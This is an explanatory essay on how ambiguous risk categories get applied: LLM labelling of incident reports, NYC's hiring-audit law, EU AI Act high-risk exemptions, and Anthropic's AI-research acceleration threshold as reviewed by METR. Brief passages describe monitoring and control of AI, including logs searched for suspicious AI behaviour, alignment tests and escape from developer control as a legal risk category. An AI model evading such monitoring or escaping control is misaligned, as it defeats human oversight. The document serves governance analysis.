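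A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other by always giving the most common answer. Suppose an engineer and a lawyer each sort the same 100 incidents and give the most common answer for all but ten, with a different ten for each person. They agree with each other on 80 incidents, while the model agrees with each of them on 90. The model's score would be the same whether the engineer's ten unusual answers were mistakes or came from knowing how the system worked.

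Suppose a hospital group starts using one model to sort all its incident reports with the MIT taxonomy. In the past, when an AI agent recommended the wrong drug, the engineer filed the case under system failures, and the doctor filed it under overreliance because a tired colleague had approved the prescription. Anyone comparing the two entries could see that the engineer and the doctor disagreed. The model files every such case under system failures, so the group now has a consistent record and can count these cases from month to month. The engineer still wants to improve the agent and the doctor still wants a second person to check prescriptions, but the record no longer shows that they disagree.

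*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes this kind of effect. Ambiguity collapse occurs when a language model is given a term with several legitimate meanings and settles on one, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally work out what the term means. In one of the paper's examples, an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" asked ChatGPT to screen its catalogue.

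People and institutions also settle the meaning of ambiguous words, as the courts did with the DSM. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think language models differ because they are cheap enough to use on a huge number of cases, their users often treat a confident answer as final, and there is usually no procedure for appealing it. The paper is a conceptual argument with examples from fields such as content moderation, hiring and law, and it does not test models on AI risk taxonomies. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose one meaning to be useful.

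Cases that don't fit any category are especially easy to lose if a model always picks the nearest one, because nobody then sees a reason to change the categories. Researchers who code interviews by hand sometimes put a passage that fits nowhere into a temporary "miscellaneous" group and later revise their categories because of it. The MIT team similarly changed its taxonomy of mitigations several times to make room for those that did not fit.

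A consistent record is still useful, particularly for tracking trends. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a steady bias largely cancels out when analysts compare periods using the same method. For the hospital, this means keeping the same model and instructions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite research in which different models applied incompatible definitions of hate speech, so a change of supplier could look like a change in the number of incidents.

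Checking one model against another is a weak safeguard. La Malfa and colleagues had two models rate the plausibility of 370 risk descriptions on a five-point scale. The models rarely gave the same score, but when the researchers grouped the scores as positive, neutral or negative, the two agreed 98.9% of the time. One model's scores for the full set of descriptions averaged 4.81 out of 5, so almost everything probably counted as positive. Chance alone would then have produced nearly as much agreement.

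Models may also introduce errors into the material being classified. When the MIT team tried using models to extract mitigations from documents, the models sometimes invented, merged or left out items. The models were more useful for suggesting categories, because a person reviewed every suggestion.

An organisation can keep some of the doubt in the record by asking for it. Mengesha and colleagues told their model to answer "indeterminate" when it was unsure whether an incident matched, and counted those incidents separately. If uncertain matches greatly outnumbered clear ones, the software displayed a warning that the question might be too narrow. The hospital could also have an engineer and a doctor label a sample of incidents before either sees the model's answers. The two need to discuss the cases where their labels differ, even if the model labels those cases consistently.

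## Legal risk categories that companies apply to themselves

Companies often decide for themselves whether a legal risk category covers their product, by comparing the definition with their own system. If the category applies, they take on duties that take time and money to meet, so they usually have a strong preference for finding that it doesn't. New York City has relied on self-classification for automated hiring tools since July 2023, and the EU will rely on it for a much longer list of uses from December 2027.

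### How much help is "substantial"?

New York's Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool". As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains, they may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices.

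The law covers software based on machine learning, statistics or similar methods that produces a "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation, if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. Under the rules of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, an employer meets this test if it relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

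Suppose an employer combines a CV score, an interview and a work sample. The law applies if the score counts for 40% and the other two for 30% each. It no longer applies if the employer cuts the score to 30% and raises the interview to 40%, although the software is the same and may favour the same people.

Many recruiters probably don't use percentages. A recruiter might read the top 20 CVs on the ranked list, pick five people for their experience, and say that experience counted most. An engineer who maintains the software can see that nobody opened a CV below twentieth place, and would say that the score decided the outcome for those candidates. The employer's lawyer could defend either reading, since the score mattered little in choosing among the 20 but was the only reason for leaving out the rest.

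### 18 audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. The students found 18 reports and 13 notices.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used any hiring software. Others may have used it but decided that it didn't "substantially" assist them, and others may have ignored the law or posted their audits where the students couldn't find them. Employers do not have to tell the public which explanation applies. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds nothing cannot tell whether an employer has obeyed the law, avoided it or broken it. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls employers' discretion over whether the law covers them "unfettered", and cites a separate count of only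 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

The audits that employers did publish reported favourable results, perhaps suspiciously so. Their main measure is the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by the rate for the group selected most often. The invented recruitment model described earlier recommended 20% of the men and 10% of the women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.5. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8.

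Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but an employer that published a ratio of 0.5 would give potential plaintiffs evidence against it. An employer with a low ratio therefore has a good reason to conclude that its tool falls outside the law's definition. Wright and colleagues suggest that this discretion may explain the good results in published audits. The audited tools may also have treated groups fairly equally, and the published audits alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

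### One violation or 17?

The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible cases, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

Two public bodies applied one law to the same companies, which is close to a test of agreement on a legal category. If the 17 cases involved 17 different companies and included the one the city found, the two reviews agreed on 16 of the 32 companies. Kappa would be about 0.06, barely better than chance. This is only a rough illustration, because the published totals don't show whether some companies accounted for several cases.

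The gap may also have more to do with how much effort the city put into enforcement than with how it read the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds incomplete documentation and inadequate checks of the bias audits to the list of problems. The city promised to adopt most of the recommendations, which it would have been less likely to do if it had read the law differently. The 17 cases were also only possible violations.

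Neither review could easily deal with employers that disclosed nothing. A newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) says the city found it particularly hard to spot non-compliance when employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit. Applicants could have complained, but they often didn't know that software had screened them.

### "High-risk" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act bans a few uses of AI. Of the systems it allows, it regulates "high-risk" ones most strictly. The developers of high-risk systems must assess and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and design the systems so that people can oversee them.

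Article 6 of the Act provides two routes into the high-risk category. The first covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if EU product law requires an outside body to check that product. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III in eight areas, including policing, education, border control and employment. Only the listed uses in each area count. In employment, they include recruiting and selecting people, for example by filtering job applications or evaluating candidates.

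A provider, broadly the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, can still claim one of four exemptions from the second route. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains them with examples.

| Exemption | A system that might qualify | A system that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Writes a job description from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has supplied | Chooses the necessary qualifications itself |
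| Improving a finished human activity | Flags contradictions in a completed assessment | Proposes a substantially different conclusion |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Flags unusual decisions for a person to review | Also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics |
| Preparatory task | Converts CVs to one format or sorts degrees into standard categories | Scores how well each candidate fits the job |

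A system cannot be exempt if it profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or performance at work. The provider decides whether an exemption applies, records its reasons and registers the system in an EU database. Regulators can overrule the provider and fine it for misclassifying a system to avoid the rules.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards companies need.

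### One CV-ranking tool, three readings

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads CVs, gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100 and lists them in order of score. Recruiters can open any CV and always make the final decision.

The engineer built the tool as two modules, one that turns CVs into structured records and one that calculates the scores. To the engineer, "high-risk" suggests software that could injure someone, such as a car's braking system, whereas a recruiter can ignore a bad ranking. The exemption for preparatory tasks also seems to fit, because the ranking comes before anyone assesses the applicants.

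The chief executive considers how likely the hiring tool is to cause the company a large loss. Customers make the hiring decisions, so complaints should go to them, and the company's risk register rates the tool "low".

The lawyer starts with Annex III, finds "evaluate candidates" and then reads the company's sales page, which promises "your five best applicants in seconds".

The European Commission agrees with the lawyer on almost every point. Under its draft guidelines, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category simply by requiring a human to take part. Ranking goes beyond preparation because it involves evaluating each case. Splitting the tool into modules doesn't help either, since regulators would assess the modules together if their joint output influences decisions about people. The guidelines give the example of a very similar tool that picks out the "top 5 candidates" and lets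 recruiters override it. The Commission classes it as high-risk because recruiters use the rankings as a primary input. A score that predicts how well someone would do a job probably also counts as profiling, which would rule out every exemption.

The lawyer is also right to look at the sales page. The tool's risk category depends on its "intended purpose", which the European Commission would look for in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. Terms of service that forbid high-risk uses would not be enough to keep the tool out of the high-risk category if the company's advertising promoted those uses.

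The engineer and the executive may still be right that the tool is accurate and that it will never lose the company money. But once a system falls under a listed use, it counts as high-risk unless an exemption applies, and nobody separately measures how dangerous it is. The tool can therefore be "low" in the company's register and "high-risk" in its legal file without contradiction. This becomes a problem if the executive sees "low" in the register and assumes that the Act's duties don't apply.

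A version of the tool that only writes a three-line summary of each CV would be harder to classify. Under the draft guidelines, software that displays an unaltered employment history may fall outside the category, while software that produces "competence profiles" used for shortlisting falls inside it. A summary is somewhere between the two. The engineer could call it factual because every line comes from the CV, but a rejected applicant might point out that the software left out their only relevant job.

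The original tool could be high-risk in Paris and exempt from Local Law 144 in New York. A New York employer that gave interviews more weight than the score could conclude that the city's law did not apply. Under the European Commission's lower threshold, a tool only has to influence the decision "appreciably". In New York the employer makes the first decision about whether the law applies, based on how it uses the score, whereas in the EU the software company makes it, based on how it intends customers to use the tool.

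### Classifying real systems

In *AI Act* (2023), appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, reported classifying 106 systems using drafts of the EU law. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not place the other 40%, so the true share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Some of the unclear cases were in employment. The results are now mainly of historical interest because they did not take account of the four exemptions.

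The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* repeated the exercise under the final Act, using the riskiest product of each of 628 German AI start-ups. This time the researchers could not conclusively classify 69 of the products, or 11%. They rated 25.4% of the other 559 as high-risk. The final text may well be clearer than the drafts, but the two results are hard to compare because the samples differ and the later study also used a language model to help classify the products. The companies did not classify themselves in either study. Start-ups with a financial interest in the result might have found the 69 unclear cases much easier to decide.

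In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) provide better evidence about self-classification. They built a web tool that turned the Act's definitions into a series of questions, and tested it with 78 employees of a global company with more than 100,000 staff. Researchers watched 11 of them classify AI projects from their own work, including software for detecting fights in train CCTV footage. The other 67 used the tool alone.

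The observed employees had trouble with the Act's basic terms, including "AI system". "Safety component" was especially difficult because the Act defines it differently from some of the EU's other product laws, including the one on machinery. An engineer who has used the machinery definition for years may apply it under the AI Act and misclassify a system without noticing. The shared term hides this disagreement especially well because both definitions are official and the engineer has learned one of them correctly.

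Some participants also misread the questions about banned uses. They imagined how somebody might misuse their system, when the questions were about what they intended it to do. Imagining misuse is a good habit in safety engineering, but here it often led them to choose the wrong category.

Only half of the observed employees who answered a follow-up survey felt confident about classifying a system using only the tool. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question of whether other EU product laws required an outside check, which depends on 20 pieces of legislation. Users opened the definitions and examples most often. Only 9% clicked to find an expert to contact, although participants rated having one available very highly.

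Schnitzer and colleagues studied the employees' confidence and difficulties more than their accuracy. Participants did not all classify the same system, so the study can't show whether an engineer and a lawyer would have reached the same answer. Because this was a research exercise, the employees had no obvious reason to prefer one answer, unlike a product team with a launch date.

### Why legislators use open terms

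Lawyers have a good defence of words like "substantially" and "materially". Legislators cannot foresee every case, so they choose a general term and leave regulators and courts to settle its limits. In the standard example, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave in 1958, a rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers cars, but somebody must decide whether it covers roller skates.

A precise definition can also make a law easier to avoid. New York City's rules define "substantially" partly by the relative weight of each criterion, so employers can see exactly how to arrange their hiring to stay outside the law. The EU's looser test is harder to avoid, but it is also harder to apply.

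Open terms can become fairly clear with use. Schnitzer and colleagues contrast the AI Act with the EU's rules on medical devices, which also sort products into risk classes but draw on decades of regulatory practice. The Commission's guidelines could help clarify the AI Act's terms sooner. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that national regulators are expected to follow them. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

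The defence depends on disputes reaching somebody who can settle them. In New York few did, because an employer that decided it was outside the law left nothing for an applicant or an official to challenge. The EU has partly closed this gap by requiring a provider that claims an exemption to enter its system in the public database and keep a written explanation. A regulator can then look through the claims and test the doubtful ones. However, a provider that decides its system was never on the Annex III list does not have to make this entry, so the makers of the CV summary tool would have good reason to prefer that conclusion.

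### Negotiating meanings in a sandbox

Regulatory sandboxes could bring some of these questions to regulators earlier. A sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company develops or tests an AI system with guidance from a public authority. Every EU country should have at least one in operation by 2 August 2027.

A sandbox brings engineers and regulators together, but they may still misunderstand each other. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an object detector that is 99% accurate. That might be fine for a security camera but unacceptable for spotting pedestrians from a driverless car. An engineer can report the figure correctly without knowing whether it satisfies the law, and a regulator may not know what the figure leaves out.

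Their proposed solution is software based on the "boundary negotiating artifact", an idea Charlotte Lee introduced in 2007. Star's boundary objects already have a form that every group recognises, whereas Lee was interested in the documents and models people use while they are still arguing about that form.

In the sandbox tool, the company first describes its system, including its purpose, users and human oversight. The participants then choose tests and checklists from a catalogue that links them to legal requirements. They see and comment on the results on a shared dashboard. The software keeps a tamper-proof log and produces a report. For the CV-ranking tool, an engineer might add a test of precision, and a regulator could ask on the dashboard why nobody had compared the selection rates of men and women. They would be discussing a specific number for one product, much as the product teams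 in Deng and colleagues' study did when they assessed fairness together.

Landa-Oregi and colleagues sought feedback on the tool from potential users in three rounds. They first described the concept to ten people at a technology conference, and only the technical ones really understood it. They then showed a prototype to 40 people at an AI festival and 60 at a workshop that included regulators. Participants still found it too focused on technical testing, and several said some companies would need help working out which category their system belonged to. The team added the descriptive form and simpler checklists, then presented the tool to 30 people at another conference and discussed it with 40 more. Both technical and non-technical users liked this version.

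That is a sensible way to design software, but it does not yet test whether the tool helps people negotiate meanings. Nobody has tried the tool in a working sandbox. The feedback came from demonstrations and informal discussions, which the designers summarised in their own notes. Confidentiality agreements kept them from publishing quotations or case details. In a stronger test, an engineer and a regulator would classify the same system separately, work through it together in the tool, and then each predict how the other would classify a new system.

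Even a successful sandbox would reach only the companies that apply to join it. Those companies already suspect that the Act covers them, or at least want to find out. Differences between national sandboxes could also let companies choose a lenient one, a risk the European Parliament has raised.

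## Danger thresholds at AI companies

Under New York's hiring law and the EU AI Act, companies apply categories that legislators wrote. The largest AI developers also write their own categories, in published policies called frontier safety frameworks. These policies cover the most severe risks of a company's most advanced models, including how the company looks for those risks and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish similar policies.

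Most frameworks depend on capability thresholds, levels of AI ability at which a company has said it will require stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's, for example, covers models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make chemical or biological weapons. Companies set thresholds in advance so that they don't have to decide how serious a danger is just when they want to launch the model that poses it.

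A threshold should lead researchers, executives and outside evaluators to a single decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's own experts assess its models and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next, then inform the board and a trust that helps govern the company. In some cases, Anthropic must also show the report to outside reviewers who have no financial interest in the company and ask them to publish their views. To reach one decision, all these people must agree on what the threshold means, whether the company has reached it and what should happen if it has.

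Anthropic has loosened the link between reaching a threshold and acting on it. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched each capability level with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, and included a commitment to pause. In February 2026 the company separated its own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. It argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. An Anthropic employee, giving personal views in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but noted that the company had always been able to revise the policy.

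### One danger, three definitions

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. They worry about this ability partly because it could make every other danger arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework.

| Threshold | What would meet it | What the company says must follow |
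|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Ambitious security projects, detailed logs of AI development, alignment tests and published risk reports |
| OpenAI, "High" | A model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
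| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | No further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security and a review of the case that the model is safe |
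| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Still stronger security and the same kind of review |

Longterm Wiki calls the three companies' 2025 frameworks conceptually similar. Their layouts are similar, but the same event would have different consequences under each. If AI doubled the pace of progress at all three companies, Anthropic would have met its threshold. OpenAI would probably have reached "High" earlier, but would be well short of the fivefold speed-up in its "Critical" definition. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether a doubling was "substantial". The doubling alone would not require any of them to stop development. At five times the old pace, OpenAI would have to stop, whereas Anthropic has no further threshold for research.

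The companies would also accept different evidence that a threshold has been met. Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold concerns what AI has already done. A model can meet OpenAI's "Critical" level through what it is able to do or through the results of using it. Anthropic's threshold covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects, so a forecast can be enough.

### What has to double

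Even within one company, "twice as fast" can mean different things. In February 2026, Anthropic defined its threshold as compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean models improving twice as fast or researchers becoming twice as productive. In April, Anthropic (2026) explained that it meant the models' progress and changed the text.

The two readings differ greatly, as an example in the policy helps to show. Suppose that in an ordinary year the computing power used for training grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which is an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in that year, which is three years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 ×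 3).

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster the researchers themselves would have to work. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, but was giving her own opinions. She assumed that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour, and if the two matter equally and only the labour speeds up, then:

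speed-up in algorithmic progress = √(speed-up in researchers' labour)

Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raised her estimate to about ten times as much because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. She called this very uncertain, but Anthropic staff had informally reported a roughly 12-fold speed-up.

If AI only doubled researchers' productivity, algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast by the same formula. In the policy's example, where algorithms and computing power contribute equally, overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast. An engineer who says "we work twice as fast now" could be describing a company far below the threshold, while an executive who had read the February wording might think the company had reached it. Somebody noticed this hidden disagreement in time, and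 changing the wording was enough to fix it.

### Was Anthropic moving twice as fast?

The April clarification did not settle whether progress had doubled. METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. METR considered a survey of how staff used the models weak evidence, partly because of its small sample, and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it.

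Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August. It again rated the risk from automated research "low", but less confidently, because its models had become too capable for its best tests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company said Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software. AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

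The private version of the August report was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

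METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, and that the public report had understated the acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

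METR and Anthropic therefore disagreed more about how to describe the facts than about the facts themselves. "Less than a factor of 2" correctly describes a speed-up of 1.97, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Someone who saw only the public report could easily have imagined 1.3. The threshold made a small difference in wording important, even though nobody could measure the speed-up precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.

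METR had also sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to work at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They examined internal data and held about 15 interviews with employees. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day as the review, estimated that the company's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

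The published evidence for this is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main results were as follows:

| | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
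| Range under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Values that would not surprise METR | About 1.3 to 3 times |

METR's doubling also differs somewhat from the doubling in Anthropic's policy. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, whereas the policy covers AI's aggregate capabilities, and many real tasks lack clear answers. The policy also compares the current pace with the fastest sustained progress Anthropic made without much help from AI. METR's earlier period ran until October 2025, and AI may already have been helping by then. If so, progress without AI would have been slower than METR's baseline, and the speed-up under Anthropic's definition would be larger than METR's figure.

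Anthropic's definition also requires that automation could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the faster pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

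People outside Anthropic might have applied the same definition in good faith and reached a different answer, because they had not seen the company's unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that anyone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. This argument fails once the unreleased models are included.

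### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's view changed quickly in the documents it filed before selling shares to the public. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

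In a report dated the previous day, Anthropic had said that a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since this one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's research as a whole.

Cotra had concluded on 6 November, from METR's assessment, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Four days later she and the company agreed on the label, but for different reasons. Her conclusion rested on progress METR had measured, whereas Anthropic's depended partly on forecasts. A later measurement could show that METR's estimate was too high, but it would be harder to show that Anthropic's expectation was unreasonable, because the company did not say in the filing which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

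It makes sense to count a forecast toward a danger threshold because a benchmark shows faster progress only after researchers have built the better model. A company that waits for the trend to become clear will act late. NASA's shuttle managers waited in a similar way, treating each safe return as a reason to fly again. However, the company making the forecast also has to live with the consequences, so it may find it convenient to expect the doubling a little later.

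### What Anthropic has to do now

The least settled question is what the November decision requires. Anthropic's policy lists its plans for this stage. Anthropic will pursue unusual research projects to protect its models from the best-equipped attackers. It will keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It will test its models' behaviour, partly by examining their internal workings, and try to get better than its paid outside testers at finding ways round its safeguards. It will report on all of this, with outside review.

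Some of this work was already under way by April, when Anthropic said it had launched the security projects. It announced seven months later that it had met the threshold. Starting early is sensible, but it makes the threshold's own effect hard to isolate. In the filing, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more.

The recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter. Under them, a developer at this stage should have a strong argument that neither a powerful state nor its own employees, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also be able to argue that its models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. Anthropic has committed to meeting this kind of standard unilaterally only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equally capable model. In that case, it would delay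 development as long as necessary.

The policy's wording is also ambiguous. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the research threshold. In November it said the threshold had been met, but also that its newest released model had not met it. A lawyer could conclude that no current model is "highly capable", so the review is not yet required. A researcher might think that deciding the threshold had been met would be pointless if it didn't trigger the requirement. METR's work suggests Anthropic is willing to accept outside review anyway, but the difference would matter if relations with a reviewer became difficult.

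People who accept the same figures still disagree about how the company should respond. Cotra called METR's assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the complete version and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the company's filing as a business plan built on AI that improves AI, with a warning that its rivals will win if it fails. Anthropic's investors therefore hope for the same event that its safety policy treats as a danger, and agreeing on the definition of "double" cannot remove that conflict of interest.

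### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, since publishing the details could increase the danger the threshold is supposed to control. Removing them also protects Anthropic's commercial secrets, and an outsider can't tell how often the two reasons coincided.

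Readers can examine the benchmark estimates, including the unfavourable ones, but Anthropic removed METR's reasons for attributing about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Readers also cannot check METR's analysis of what might slow progress. METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which matters a great deal for deciding how urgently to act. Forecasts of future models' results are also missing, although Anthropic relied on expectations about future models when it declared the threshold met.

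Publishing the removed evidence would not necessarily have produced agreement. METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. But other specialists could have tested those interpretations. For now, the public depends on METR's judgement and on its right to disclose when removed information affected its conclusions.

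The terms of external review have varied between projects. For METR's summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), Anthropic supplied much of the evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and could edit the text before METR approved it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing. "External review" can therefore mean a few days with a document or eleven weeks inside the company, so anyone who cites it as evidence of safety needs to specify which kind took place.

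### "Catastrophic" in California, "systemic" in Europe

Legislators have tried to set a minimum standard for the companies' frameworks. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

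Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" differently from California law, reserving it for the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems. An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people would be catastrophic in California's sense but might not be in Anthropic's. The company explains the difference in a footnote and deals with the legal definition in separate documents. An engineer who moves between the two sets of documents without reading the footnote may not realise that the meanings differ, especially as both use the phrase for very bad outcomes.

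The EU uses "systemic risk" for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. This is separate from the AI Act's high-risk category, which depends mainly on how a system is used. A systemic risk is one that can spread widely and significantly affect the EU market, because of a model's reach or because of harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The EU's Code of Practice for these models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Companies that follow it must examine four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

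The two legal terms overlap on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A model that manipulated millions of voters could pose a systemic risk under the European code without fitting any of the kinds of incident listed in California's SB 53. AI that only made research faster would not fit either list by itself. The code tells companies to consider a model's ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. Under SB 53, faster research would count only if it created a risk of one of the listed incidents.

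Neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies how much acceleration is too much. SB 53 requires companies to describe the thresholds they use, and the European code asks them to define measurable levels of risk and decide which are acceptable. Regulators can therefore check whether a company has a threshold and keeps to it, but they will still receive definitions as different as a doubling of progress and a fivefold speed-up.

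### Should companies share a threshold?

The best argument for separate definitions is that nobody yet knows how to write a good one. Anthropic had to clarify what it meant by "double" within weeks, and by August its best task-based tests could no longer show whether its models were approaching the threshold. If a regulator had made those tests compulsory for every company in 2025, it might still have been trying to replace them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. Companies that try different definitions can find out which ones fail, provided they publish enough for others to learn too.

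Each company's definition of a danger threshold also has to fit that company, because the same model could be more dangerous in one laboratory than in another. A company with little computing power for experiments, for example, might gain less from faster researchers than one with plenty. Anthropic's definition depends on its own past rate of progress, OpenAI's on what its researchers could do in 2024, and Google DeepMind's partly on the work of Google's teams.

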